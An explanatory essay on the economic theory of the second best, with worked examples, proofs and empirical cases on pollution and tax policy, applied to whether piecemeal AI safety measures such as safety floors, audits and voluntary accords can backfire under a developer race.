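# The theory of the second best as a model of why AI safety measures backfire

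## What is the theory of the second best, and why apply it to AI strategy?

The theory of the second best is a result in welfare economics, which compares how well off different arrangements leave people. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published it in 1956. An ideal outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that when one of them cannot hold, meeting the others is generally no longer best, and that fixing one fault can leave people worse off overall. A similar worry in debates about artificial intelligence is that a sensible safety measure might do harm because AI developers are racing one another, regulation is weak, or developers are rewarded for the wrong things.

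Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, illustrates the idea with a cook who has promised friends a chocolate cake but has no chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe exactly would be a mistake, and the cook does better to buy a cake or bake something else. The example shows why the remaining steps stop being good advice once one step is impossible. Showing how fixing one fault can do damage requires an example with two faults, and the usual one is a monopolist that pollutes.

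### A monopolist that pollutes

Suppose a single firm sells a product for which demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold. At a price of 100 nobody buys, and the firm sells one more unit each time it lowers the price by 1. Each unit costs the firm 20 to make and causes pollution that does 30 of harm to people outside the sale, so its full cost to society is 50.

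Welfare here means the value that buyers place on the product, less both of those costs. Q units are worth 100Q − Q²/2 to their buyers, and subtracting 50 a unit leaves

W = 50Q − Q²/2.

Taxes and profits do not appear in the formula because they only move money between people. Welfare, W, peaks at 1,250 at 50 units, where the last buyer values the product at exactly the 50 it costs society. This is the *first best*, the best outcome attainable when every condition for an optimum holds. In this market, the conditions are that firms sell at cost and that this cost includes the harm they do.

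Neither holds. A *distortion* is anything that would by itself keep the first best out of reach, and this market has two. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) prefers "sources of divergence" because he finds "distortion" too narrow, but "distortion" is the common term.

One distortion is market power. To sell an extra unit, the monopolist has to lower its price on all the others, so the extra unit brings in only 100 − 2Q. The firm stops where that equals its own cost of 20, at 40 units and a price of 60. The other distortion is the unpriced harm from pollution. Competing firms would ignore it, like the monopolist, and would push the price down to 20 and sell 80 units, which is far too many.

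At 40 units, welfare is 2,000 − 800 = 1,200, only 50 short of the ideal. The shortfall is small because monopoly holds output down while free pollution pushes it up, so the two errors partly cancel out.

Suppose a regulator applies the textbook remedy for pollution, a Pigouvian tax equal to the harm that each unit does. The tax of 30 raises the monopolist's cost per unit from 20 to 50. The firm cuts output until 100 − 2Q = 50, which leaves 25 units, and welfare drops to 1,250 − 312.5 = 937.5. If a competition authority instead breaks up the monopoly and nobody taxes the pollution, output doubles from the original 40 units to 80, and welfare falls even further, to 4,000 − 3,200 = 800. Doing both gives 50 units and the maximum welfare of 1,250.

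| | Pollution untaxed | Pollution taxed at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | 40 units, welfare 1,200 | 25 units, welfare 937.5 |
| **Competition** | 80 units, welfare 800 | 50 units, welfare 1,250 |

The tax alone and the break-up alone are each a *piecemeal fix*, a measure that removes or reduces one distortion and leaves the others in place. Each also produces a *reversal*, meaning that it would help if it were the only change needed but makes the overall outcome worse because another distortion remains. In a competitive market, the tax improves the outcome by 450, from 800 to 1,250. Applied to the monopolist, the same tax worsens the outcome by 262.5.

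That difference comes from *interaction*, which means that the harm from one distortion depends on the size of another. Without interaction there is no second-best problem. If the tax were worth 450 under any market structure, the regulator could impose it without considering the monopoly. Lipsey similarly says that removing a distortion directly is certain to raise welfare only in an imaginary world with no other distortions.

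### The best policy when the monopoly must stay

Suppose the regulator cannot end the monopoly and can only tax or subsidise the firm. The regulator still wants 50 units. At that output, an extra unit adds 100 − 2 × 50 = 0 to the monopolist's revenue, so the firm will make 50 units only if an extra unit costs it nothing. Each unit costs 20 to produce, so the right policy is to pay this polluter a subsidy of 20 a unit to produce more.

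The outcome under that subsidy is the *second best*, the best outcome attainable when at least one condition for an optimum cannot hold. In this example it reaches the full 1,250 because pollution rises in step with output, so the right level of output also gives the right level of pollution. If the firm could also choose how cleanly to produce, a subsidy on output would give it no reason to clean up, and the second best would normally be worse than the first best.

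The figure of 20 follows from a general formula that Simpson gives in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly* and credits to earlier writers. The best tax equals the harm from one more unit of pollution, minus the firm's markup times the change in output per unit of pollution. The markup is the firm's price minus its unit cost, including the tax. In the example, each unit of output produces one unit of pollution, the price is 50, and the firm's unit cost after the subsidy is zero. The harm is 30, so the best tax is 30 − 50 = −20, a subsidy of 20.

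The economist James Buchanan raised this problem in 1969 in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure*. *Cap and Trade Policies in the Presence of Monopoly and Distortionary Taxation* (Fullerton and Metcalf, 2002) credits him as the first to note that Pigou's rule needs changing when the polluter is a monopolist. A tax reduces pollution but also cuts the output of a firm that already produces too little, so nobody can say in advance whether the tax is desirable at all. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?*, Buchanan concluded that governments should charge polluters for the full harm only in "situations of competition".

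Whether the tax backfires depends on how much harm each unit does. If that harm is d instead of 30, the best tax on the monopolist is 2d − 80, for any d up to 80, at which point the product stops being worth making. When d is below 40, the best policy is a subsidy. At 40 the two distortions cancel and the best tax is zero. Above 40 some tax is right, though a smaller one than Pigou's rule would set. A tax equal to the full harm lowers welfare when d is below about 53 and raises it when d is higher.

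If the harm is 60 per unit, the untaxed monopolist still makes 40 units, and their value to buyers equals their cost to society, so welfare is zero. A tax of 60 raises welfare to 150. The maximum is 200, at 20 units, but the monopolist responds to the tax by cutting output to 10, which leaves welfare 50 short. This is a *partial offset*, a response that cancels part of a measure's benefit but leaves its overall effect positive. Partial offsets are easy to mistake for reversals, because in both cases the measure delivers less than its supporters expected. But a regulator facing a partial offset should still act, while one facing a reversal should hold off or do something else.

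Some measures do harm for reasons unrelated to a remaining distortion, and the theory of the second best does not explain these cases. For example, with the harm back at 30, a tax of 100 would close down even a perfectly competitive market and reduce welfare from 800 to zero.

### Where the theorem came from

The 1956 paper grew out of work on customs unions, groups of countries that abolish tariffs among themselves but keep them against everyone else. A customs union is a piecemeal fix that removes some trade barriers and leaves others in place. Jacob Viner had shown in 1950 that such a union can do harm, because members may switch from a cheaper supplier outside it to a more expensive one inside.

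Lipsey was writing his doctorate on the subject. By his account, he was reading an article on customs unions by Andrew Ozga when he noticed that several economists were finding the same result in different settings without recognising how general it was. Lancaster came into the room and said he had had a similar thought while reading Paul Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He wondered why anyone should insist on satisfying some of the conditions for an optimum when they could not all be met. Lancaster had a proof by the afternoon. Harry Johnson, an editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, urged them to work together and connect the proof to the existing literature, because a proof alone would probably go unnoticed.

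In Lancaster's recollection, the two men had the idea at the same moment in conversation, and then each wrote a draft without knowing the other was doing so, until Johnson told them to combine their work. Gradoz compares the accounts and finds that they differ mainly over who deserves the credit. The published paper contained many mathematical slips, which both men later corrected in reprints.

Lipsey and Lancaster acknowledged that they were building on earlier work. Vilfredo Pareto and Samuelson had each observed that if some of the conditions for an optimum fail, there is no reason to presume that meeting the others will help. James Meade had used the term "second best" in *Trade and Welfare* (1955) and worked through many particular cases. Lipsey and Lancaster stated the general result and proved it.

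Lipsey's contribution included an example of how much second-best policy can depend on details. A small country makes one good, X, and imports two others, Y and Z. It cannot change its duty on Z and must choose a duty on Y. The best choice is generally not the zero duty a free trader would recommend, because the duty on Z already leads people to buy too much X and too little Z. If people use Y together with X, the duty on Y should be higher than the duty on Z, since this discourages them from buying X. If Y is a substitute for both, the best duty is somewhere between zero and the duty on Z. If people use Y together with Z, the country should subsidise Y to encourage them to buy more Z. The government therefore needs to know which goods people use together, and which they substitute for each other, before it can choose between a high duty, a low duty and a subsidy.

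### The question about AI

AI development has several distortions at once. A handful of companies are in a *contest*, meaning they compete for a prize, such as market leadership, that a developer is more likely to win by arriving earlier. They also share a risk of catastrophe, for instance from losing control of a very capable system. A developer's speed adds to this risk, and the developer ignores the part that falls on others, called the *hazard externality*. Both terms come from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026).

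Regulation is light. In September 2026 six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to safety controls and audits, but the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and, as Gan points out, does not limit the speed of development. A *common rule*, meaning a limit that binds every developer at once, would go further. A *safety floor* is a legal minimum level of safety that one or more developers must meet. Customers and officials can read a test score or a published policy far more easily than they can judge how safe a system is, so developers are rewarded more for scores and policies than for safety.

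In a well-ordered world, better safety techniques, a legal minimum for safety, or a developer's choice to go slowly would make AI safer. Do these measures still help in the actual world?

The polluting monopolist suggests that fixing one fault can backfire when faults restrain one another. In Gan's model, the contest and the hazard externality both push developers to move too fast, so removing either one lowers the risk even if the other remains. For a fix to backfire, the fault it removes must have been restraining another, as the technology's danger might if it made developers hesitate.

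Nobody appears to have applied the theorem to AI strategy by name. Gan builds on the economics of patent races and does not cite Lipsey and Lancaster. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) uses an older result, the first welfare theorem, which holds that perfectly competitive markets are efficient under certain conditions. It lists conditions that may fail once AI systems act on people's behalf, such as the absence of unpriced effects on others, and treats taxes, liability or regulation as ways to restore those conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster's 1956 paper warned against fixing such failures one at a time.

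Other work comes closer to the theorem in substance. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) gives a numerical example with two sectors, in which a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare and a charge in the other lowers it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety floor can reduce safety when it binds only the firms that adapt a general AI model to particular uses. The comparison between AI strategy and the second best therefore rests on models that share the theorem's structure but do not use its name. A measure that does harm in one of these models counts as a reversal only if it would have helped without the other distortions.

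## When exactly does fixing one problem make the whole worse?

The example of the polluting monopolist shows that fixing one problem can make the whole worse, but not how common the conditions for this are. The 1956 proof shows why the rules for a first best stop applying once one of them fails. A simpler calculation with two distortions then gives the point at which a fix starts to do harm.

### The proof

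Suppose a society chooses n quantities, x₁ to xₙ, such as the amounts of different goods. It aims to maximize F(x₁, …, xₙ), the value of the combination it chooses. Resources are limited, so making more of one good means making less of another. The equation G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0 describes the combinations that use up exactly what is available.

Write Fᵢ for the value that one more small unit of good i adds, and Gᵢ for the resources that this unit takes. At the best attainable point,

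Fᵢ = λGᵢ for every good i.

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the value of having slightly more resources. The equation says that every good must add value in proportion to the resources it takes. If one good added more than its share, moving resources towards it would raise F. Dividing the condition for good i by the condition for good n removes λ:

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ.

The left side is how much of good n people would give up for one more unit of good i. The right side is how much less of good n producers can make if they make that extra unit. If people would trade three apples for a pear, and growing another pear means growing only two fewer apples, the country should grow more pears. Economists call these rules for a first best the Paretian conditions, after Vilfredo Pareto.

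Now suppose the rule for good 1 fails, and nobody can repair it:

F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1.

If a monopolist sells good 1 at twice its cost while good n sells at cost, k is 2. Real monopolists change their markups when demand changes, and Lipsey agrees with critics that a constant k is unrealistic. He and Lancaster meant the constant k as an illustration.

The society has to maximise F again, this time under both constraints. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, works through the algebra, which leads to

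Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ.

Here β has the meaning that λ had before. Hᵢ is the amount by which one more unit of good i would move F₁/Fₙ − k·G₁/Gₙ, the expression that the second constraint holds at zero. The second multiplier, μ, is the value of relaxing that constraint slightly, and it is zero only if the constraint costs nothing. Dividing as before gives

Fᵢ/Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ)/(βGₙ + μHₙ).

The original rule, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ, still holds only if μ is zero or if Hᵢ/Gᵢ happens to equal Hₙ/Gₙ. Otherwise the best policy breaks the rule for good i as well, even though the society could follow it.

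How much people want of good 1 depends on what else they have, so every other good affects the one distorted market. The term μHᵢ is the value of that effect. Lancaster's example, which Gradoz quotes, has three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly that nobody can change, and a monopoly whose price the government sets. The government should generally set that price above cost, because at cost people would buy too much of the regulated product and too little of the unregulated monopolist's.

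Hᵢ contains terms such as F₁ᵢ, the effect of an extra unit of good i on the value of an extra unit of good 1. That effect can be positive or negative, so the algebra alone does not show which way policy should depart from the rule, or how far. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956) therefore conclude in *The General Theory of Second Best* that an economy that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily, or even probably, better than one that meets fewer. Removing one obstacle may raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. They also see no reason to assume that an economy with equally strong monopolies in every industry does better than one where their strength varies.

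### A test for two distortions

The theorem describes the best policy when one first-best rule can't be followed, but it doesn't establish whether a particular fix will help. A government might be so far from the second best that following the first-best rule still improves matters. Lipsey and Lancaster noted that James Meade had instead assumed many distortions and asked what happens when one of them changes. They thought his approach probably suited practical policy better, and it leads to a usable test.

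Let x and y be the sizes of two distortions, and measure welfare from the first best, so that W is zero when both are absent:

W = −½(ax² + by² + 2cxy).

The squares appear because a small departure from an optimum does very little harm, and the harm grows faster than the departure. The positive numbers a and b measure how harmful each distortion is on its own, and c measures how the two interact. If c is positive, each distortion makes the other more harmful, and if c is negative, they offset each other. The test also requires ab to be greater than c², which ensures that any combination of the two distortions is worse than having neither.

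Removing x while y stays changes welfare by

½ax² + cxy.

The first part is the gain from the fix if x were the only distortion, and it is always positive. The second part is the interaction between the two distortions. The total is negative only if c is negative and y is greater than ax/(2|c|), where |c| is the absolute value of c. Fixing one problem therefore makes the whole worse only if the distortions offset each other and the remaining one is large enough.

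Take a = b = 1, c = −0.8 and x = 1. The threshold is 1/1.6 = 0.625.

| Size of y | W before the fix | W after removing x | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0 | +0.500 |
| 0.5 | −0.225 | −0.125 | +0.100 |
| 0.625 | −0.195 | −0.195 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.200 | −0.500 | −0.300 |
| 1.5 | −0.425 | −1.125 | −0.700 |

When y is 0.5, the fix brings only a fifth of the benefit it would have brought alone. This is a partial offset, and the fix is still worth making. When y is 1, the same fix makes the whole worse, which is a reversal.

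Between the cases where reducing x helps and those where it does harm, there is a range where a partial reduction is best. For a given y, the best size of x is |c|y/a, which is 0.8y in the example. If y is 1, cutting x from 1 to 0.8 raises W slightly, from −0.20 to −0.18, but cutting x to 0 lowers W to −0.50. Someone who saw the small cut succeed might well conclude that complete removal would do even better. Once y is above 1.25, even the smallest cut in x below 1 does harm.

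The order of repairs can matter too. With x still at 1, removing y first lowers welfare if y is less than 1.6. So when y lies between 0.625 and 1.6, each fix backfires on its own and only the two together reach the first best, as with the polluting monopolist. If y is 2, it is safe to remove y first, which raises W from −0.9 to −0.5, and then x, which raises W to zero. Both single fixes can backfire only when the interaction is strong, with |c| greater than half the square root of ab.

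With more than two distortions, the term cxy becomes a sum of such terms, one for each remaining distortion. Some may be positive and others negative, so having many remaining distortions does not by itself make a reversal likely. Anyone who predicts a reversal has to show that the remaining distortions, taken together, were offsetting the harm from the one being removed by enough to outweigh the direct gain from removing it.

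The formula is an approximation that works best near the first best, and the thresholds shift when distortions are large. It also holds y constant, so x and y have to measure underlying faults, such as a firm's market power, rather than behaviour such as the firm's output, which changes in response to the fix.

### How the tariff example depends on what goes with what

The sign of the interaction is often hard to guess. In Lipsey and Lancaster's small trading country, it depends on which goods people use together. The country makes bread, imports coffee and a third good, and has a fixed duty on coffee. If the third good is butter, which people eat with bread, the best duty on it is higher than the coffee duty. If it is sugar, which people take with coffee, the best duty is negative, meaning a subsidy. If it is a substitute for both bread and coffee, the best duty is between zero and the coffee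 duty.

Lipsey gives a welfare formula for a country whose people always spend a third of their income on each of three goods, a case where the third good is a substitute for both of the others. By this formula, if the duty on coffee is y, the best duty on the third good is y/(2 + y). If the duty on coffee is 100%, the best duty on the third good is 33%.

The effects are modest. If the government returns the revenue to people, the coffee duty alone leaves them as well off as they would be with 95.2% of their free-trade consumption. Adding a 33% duty on the third good raises this to 96.2%, while a 100% duty on both imports lowers it to 94.5%. Abolishing a 33% duty on the third good would therefore make people worse off. Abolishing a 100% duty on it would help, but less than cutting it to 33%.

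The two-distortion test gives nearly the same answer. For small duties in this country, a and b are both 2/9 and c is −1/9, so abolishing the duty on the third good does harm whenever the coffee duty is larger. With a coffee duty of 100%, the exact formula shows that abolishing the other duty does harm only if it is below about 79%, whereas the approximation puts the threshold at 100%. The approximation is rough for duties this large, but it gets the direction right.

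Lipsey and Lancaster pointed out that a different problem has the same mathematics. A government cannot tax leisure, so an income tax makes people take too much of it, just as the coffee duty makes people buy too much bread. W. J. Corlett and D. C. Hague had shown in 1953 that the government can do better by taxing goods at unequal rates, with the highest rates on goods that people use in their free time. It would tax golf clubs heavily, for example, for the same reason that it would put a high duty on butter. In both cases, the better policy counteracts an existing distortion, which equal treatment would leave in place despite looking neutral.

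### When the ordinary rules survive

Some goods have no effect on the distorted market, so Hᵢ in the proof is zero for them. If it is zero for two goods, i and j, the condition for that pair reduces to the ordinary rule, Fᵢ/Fⱼ = Gᵢ/Gⱼ. This kind of independence between parts of a problem is called *separability*.

Even then, the rule may hold only in part. Suppose the trading country also imports a fourth good, and people always spend a quarter of their income on each of the four. With coffee taxed at 100%, the best duty on each of the other two imports is 33%. Because the rates are equal, people still choose between those two imports according to their true costs, as the first-best rule requires. But neither duty is zero, because both goods still compete with bread.

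Davis and Whinston raised separability as a limit on the theorem in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best* (1962, published in a journal in 1965). Lipsey agrees that if two parts of an economy are separable, meaning that they do not affect each other, there can be no second-best problem between them. He and Lancaster had set such cases aside by assuming that everything depended on everything else. Other economists took the exception to mean that the problem was manageable. Lipsey disagrees, because he knows of few, if any, cases in which anyone has shown separability empirically.

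His reply is a strong argument against the claim that the ordinary rules are exactly right, but a weaker argument that following them will do harm. In the two-distortion test, full separability means that c is zero, and a c close to zero is nearly as reassuring. If c is −0.1 instead of −0.8, with the other numbers unchanged, the remaining distortion has to reach 5 instead of 0.625 before removing x backfires. Interactions may therefore be everywhere but mostly too weak to turn a good policy into a bad one.

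In a well-known case from public finance, separability makes the ordinary rules hold again. Governments cannot observe how able people are, so they tax income instead, which discourages work. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that adding special taxes on some goods, as Corlett and Hague's result suggests, does not help if the income tax can take any shape, everybody has the same tastes for goods, and those tastes do not depend on how much people work. Gauthier and Laroque (2009), in *Separability and public finance*, explain why such results hold. Once everyone's pre-tax income is given, the problem of dividing up the goods has none of the constraints that created the second-best problem, so its solution follows first-best rules. The result still holds if tastes differ with something the government can see, such as family size, as long as the income tax can depend on it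 too.

It fails if tastes reveal something the government cannot see. Gauthier and Laroque give an example with two people, one more productive than the other, who each want a different good and nothing else. The two goods cost the same to make. In the first best, the more productive person does all the work and both consume equal amounts. Without taxes on goods, the government cannot achieve this, because the more productive person would do better to stop working and live on the income meant for the other.

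Suppose the government makes the productive person's favourite good more than about 7.4 times as expensive as the other good, and raises her income enough to cover the price as long as she works. If she stopped working, she would get the less productive person's income, which would buy her very little, so she keeps working. As long as the price gap is not so large that the less productive person wants to copy her, the country reaches the first best, even though a gap of that size would be an enormous distortion by the ordinary rule.

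### Which obstacles matter outside economics

The proof does not require F to be welfare or the x's to be goods. Lipsey and Lancaster noted this in passing, and the political philosopher Wiens takes it up. Other philosophers had used the theorem to question policies and institutions, but not principles. Wiens argues that it can also apply to principles, such as the right balance between freedom and equality, if a theorist reaches them by weighing several values that people cannot fully realize together.

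People in these debates often use simple stories in place of the theorem. In Amartya Sen's example, someone who prefers red wine to white may prefer either to a mixture, even though the mixture is closer to red than white is. Wiens thinks such stories miss what is surprising about the theorem, since people don't expect mixed wine to be good. In Lipsey and Lancaster's model, by contrast, small changes in quantities cause only small changes in value, so getting close to the ideal seems safe.

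Wiens's own example does not illustrate his general proof, though the proof is unaffected. A society has levels of equality (e), freedom (f) and security (s), each between 0 and 1. Its value is e × f × s, and it can only reach combinations for which f + e²s² = 1. In the ideal society, freedom is about 0.67, the balance of freedom to security satisfies f/s = 2se², and the balance of freedom to equality satisfies f/e = 2es². Wiens fixes the first balance at twice its ideal value, which raises freedom to 0.8. He concludes that the society should then give up the second balance too, although he thinks it could still be met. However, both equations reduce to f = 2e²s², so a society that breaks one always breaks the other.

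The more useful part of Wiens's paper compares three kinds of obstacle to see which trigger the theorem. The theorem applies when an obstacle fixes the balance between two quantities at the wrong value, as the monopolist's markup does. He finds that obstacles that cap a single quantity, or make some quantities harder to obtain, call only for the adjustments one would expect. Political theorists, however, often write as though any departure from ideal conditions triggers the theorem.

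The proof confirms this. If the second constraint is a cap on x₁, the amounts of the other goods don't affect whether it is met, so Hᵢ is zero for all of them. The rules relating those goods still hold, although the best amounts may change. If costs change, G changes, and the rules keep the same form but use the new costs. More generally, a second constraint invalidates the rule for a good only if the quantity of that good affects whether the constraint is met.

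By this standard, one of the original paper's illustrations looks mistaken. Lipsey and Lancaster cite work by Arthur Smithies on a firm that has to use at least a minimum amount of one input. They report that the firm maximises its profit only by departing from the usual hiring rule for all its other inputs. But if the minimum is the only constraint, the firm should still follow that rule and buy each of the other inputs up to the point where the last unit costs as much as it earns.

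If nobody knows how to make an AI system safer than a certain level, that limit is a cap, and a cap alone gives no reason to abandon other sensible precautions. A race, by contrast, leads developers to trade safety for speed at a rate that ignores the harm to others. The theorem can apply to this wrong balance.

### Does the theorem tell against getting close to an ideal?

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, accepts the theorem but thinks it shows much less than people suppose. The theorem is about ratios, so even if a society cannot have the ideal combination of quantities, the best combination within reach may still include some of the ideal amounts. The proof also requires that the quantities trade off against one another and that their value does not separate into independent parts. Schwarz takes the second requirement to suggest that the quantities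 are not basic goods, meaning things valuable in themselves.

Suppose instead that the quantities are basic goods and that total value is the sum of what each contributes. If more of each good is always better, Schwarz finds it plausible that the best attainable state is also the one closest to the ideal. This may not hold if more isn't always better. For example, if the ideal amount of something is 7 and only amounts below 6 are possible, 2 might be better than 5.

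Whether Schwarz's claim holds depends on how one measures closeness to the ideal. Suppose there are two basic goods, one worth 1 per unit and the other worth 10, and the ideal is 10 units of each. A state with 10 units of the first and 8 of the second is 2 units short and worth 90. A state with 5 of the first and 10 of the second is 5 units short but worth 105. If one counts units, the better state is further from the ideal. If one weighs each shortfall by the value lost, the better state is closer and the claim holds, but it gives little guidance because "closest" then means little more than "best".

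His distinction between basic goods and other quantities is still useful for policy. *Assessing Ideal Theories* makes the related point that the theorem does not refute the general idea of using an ideal as a target for reform. Taxes and duties are means, and the theorem gives us reason not to judge an economy by how many of them match the textbook. In AI policy, audits, safety floors and published tests are also means, and a country with more of them is not necessarily safer. A lower chance of catastrophe is much closer to a basic good, and the theorem gives no reason against pursuing it.

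## How often has this happened in real economies?

Economists cannot observe welfare directly, so the evidence on reversals comes from models. Researchers fit a model to data on a real industry or economy, then run it with and without a reform. Several such studies have found reversals, mostly in policies to limit pollution.

### Carbon pricing in the cement industry

In 1984, Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann responded to Buchanan's warning about taxing polluting monopolists, arguing that the gains from a pollution tax would in practice probably far exceed any losses from weak competition. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan compared the two effects in the American cement industry in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (2013). They published the final version in 2016, with somewhat different figures, and summarised it for Microeconomic Insights.

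Making a ton of cement releases about a ton of carbon dioxide, and five companies own more than half of American capacity. Cement is expensive to move by road, so three-quarters of it travels less than 110 miles, and most regions have only a few sellers. But it is cheap to move by sea, and in 2006 imports supplied 65% of the cement in Seattle and none in Dallas or Denver. An American carbon tax would therefore leave two distortions in place, the companies' market power and the untaxed emissions of foreign plants. If imports replaced American cement, some of the emissions would move abroad, which economists call leakage.

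The researchers used records of cement plants from 1980 to 2006, when 12 plants opened and 51 closed. They combined these with data on prices and trade to estimate what it costs to build, expand or close a plant, and how buyers and importers respond to prices. In the 2013 version, a 1% rise in cement prices cuts purchases by about 2% and raises imports by about 2.5%. They then simulated thirty years in which companies decide each year whether to enter, expand, shrink or leave, given what their rivals do. Their main measure of welfare is the total gains to American buyers, cement companies and the government, minus the harm from emissions at home and abroad.

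They compared four ways of charging for carbon:

- a plain tax, which has the same effect in the model as auctioning permits
- free permits based on past production
- free permits in proportion to current production, which act as a subsidy on output
- a tax with a matching tax on the carbon in imports.

In the published results, when the charge on a ton of carbon dioxide equals the harm it does, all four policies lower welfare if that harm is less than $40. At $30, the plain tax lowers welfare by $18 billion. Above $40, the output subsidy and the import tax each turn the loss into a gain, but free permits based on past production still lower welfare substantially at values below $60.

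These losses are reversals, because the same charge would raise welfare in a competitive industry without untaxed imports. Market power seems enough to cause them, because even the scheme with an import tax, which deals with leakage, lowers welfare when a ton of carbon dioxide does less than $40 of damage.

The best tax is smaller than the harm. If the harm is $45 a ton and there is no import tax, the best tax is $15 inland and $5 on the coast, where leakage is a problem as well as market power. With an import tax, the best coastal tax rises to $25, which is higher than the inland tax because coastal companies face more competition.

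The 2013 version is more pessimistic about the plain tax. When the tax equals the harm, it lowers welfare at every value the researchers tried, up to $65. For a harm of $55 a ton, they compared charging the full $55 with charging whatever single national price worked best:

| Scheme | Welfare change at the full $55 | Welfare change at the best price |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tax | −$14.2 billion | +$2.8 billion, at $10 |
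| Free permits, past production | −$5.4 billion | +$3.3 billion, at $21 |
| Free permits, current production | +$2.9 billion | +$3.0 billion, at $50 |
| Tax plus import tax | +$5.7 billion | +$10.4 billion, at $25 |

At $21 a ton, the American government's standard estimate of the harm at the time, the best price was zero under all four schemes.

Much of the damage comes from plant closures. When the researchers kept every plant open at its existing size, a $21 charge had very little effect on welfare. Many plants were already running at full capacity, so the tax reduced their profits without reducing their output. When companies could close or shrink their plants, the remaining plants had fewer rivals and charged more.

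The model leaves out cleaner fuels and carbon capture, which makes the charges look more costly than they would be. It assumes that extra imports come from extra production abroad, though foreign companies might instead divert cement from other customers. It also ignores the benefit of cutting other pollutants from the same kilns. These choices all make the model more likely to show a reversal, so the true threshold may well be lower than $40. Fowlie and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how buyers and importers respond to prices are also imprecise.

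### Carbon limits and taxes on work

A carbon policy can also worsen a distortion in the labour market, which seems to have little to do with pollution, as Parry and Oates (1998) explain in *Policy Analysis in a Second-Best World*. They cite an estimate that income, payroll and sales taxes together leave American workers with about 40% less than their employers pay for an extra hour of work. Suppose an hour's work is worth $25 to an employer and the worker keeps $15. If she decides $15 is no longer quite worth it and works an hour less, she gains free time worth about $15, but society loses $25 of output.

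A limit on carbon makes goods more expensive, so wages buy less and people work slightly less. Labour income is about three-quarters of national income, so the loss from even a tiny drop in hours can exceed the benefit of reducing pollution. If the policy raises money, the government can use it to cut taxes on work, which recovers some or all of the loss.

*When Can Carbon Abatement Policies Increase Welfare?* (Parry, Williams and Goulder, 1998) estimates the size of this effect with a model of the American economy. It compares a carbon tax whose revenue pays for cuts in labour taxes with a carbon quota that the government hands out free. The tax can raise welfare if cutting carbon has any benefit at all, but the free quota can do so only if the benefit is at least $17.80 per ton of carbon. Cutting emissions by 10% costs more than three times as much under the quota as under the tax, and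 a 5% cut costs almost six times as much.

Lans Bovenberg and Lawrence Goulder (1996) made a similar calculation, which Parry and Oates report. If a ton of carbon does $50 of harm and the government returns the revenue to households as a lump sum, any carbon tax makes the country worse off, so the best tax is zero. If the government uses the revenue to cut income tax instead, the best tax is $27 a ton. If a ton does $100 of harm, the best tax is $31 with lump-sum payments and $68 with income tax cuts. In the last three cases the tax's benefit is only partly offset, so a tax is still worth having, though it should be well below the full harm.

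For a policy that does not cut other taxes, the threshold is $17.80 in one study and above $50 in the other. Parry and colleagues also say that the costs of the quota depend on how strongly people's working hours respond to wages, which is hard to measure.

The estimated harm from carbon matters just as much. Parry and colleagues concluded that a free quota would reduce welfare because most estimates of the benefit were below their threshold. They cite William Nordhaus's central estimate of $5 per ton of carbon. The cement researchers used the official American figure of $21 per ton of carbon dioxide, which is about $77 per ton of carbon. At that value a small free quota would easily pass the test, even allowing for inflation, and the reversal would disappear without any change in the labour market.

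### Fixes that helped although other distortions remained

The American programme to cut sulphur pollution looked vulnerable to the same problem. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the government set out to halve national sulphur emissions and gave away the pollution permits, so the programme raised costs without raising money to cut other taxes. *Revenue-Raising vs. Other Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Goulder, Parry and Burtraw, 1996) found that existing taxes greatly weaken the case for such policies.

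Even so, free sulphur permits raised welfare under central estimates of the benefits, according to a 1997 study by Goulder and others that Parry and colleagues describe. The benefits of cutting sulphur were large compared with the cost, so the loss in the labour market offset only part of the gain. Carbon differed because economists at the time thought the benefits of cutting it were fairly low compared with the cost.

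A remaining distortion can also make fixing another one more valuable. Monopoly prices raise the cost of living and so discourage work, just as a carbon limit does. In 1997 Edgar Browning recalculated the cost of monopoly with existing taxes included, and was surprised to find it many times larger than the usual estimates. Reducing monopoly power is therefore worth more when work is taxed. Import tariffs, farm price supports and licensing rules that keep people out of occupations also raise prices, so Parry and Oates expect that removing any of them would bring an extra benefit in the labour market.

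In these cases the interaction in the two-distortion test is positive, so a reversal cannot happen. The tax on work therefore weakens the case for one group of reforms and strengthens it for another. A general warning that "other distortions remain" is not enough to tell which group a reform belongs to.

### How far do distortions extend?

Economists have long disagreed about how much of the economy they need to examine before recommending a reform. Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that the task was manageable because, for small policy changes, only activities that are both significantly distorted and affected by the policy matter. He judged that there were usually few of these. An analyst can ignore a good that sells for what it costs society to make, since producing slightly more or less of it changes benefits and costs by about the same amount.

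Lipsey rejected that judgement in his 2007 essay. As a first approximation, he put the share of activities with distortions at "close to 100%". Most firms set their own prices rather than accept a market price. Many employers pay according to long-term arrangements that do not track what a worker produces at the time. Taxes, regulations, poor information and unpriced effects on others are everywhere, and some markets do not exist. Lipsey also knew of no evidence that a typical policy affects only a few activities, and he argued that anyone who claims this needs to show it case by case.

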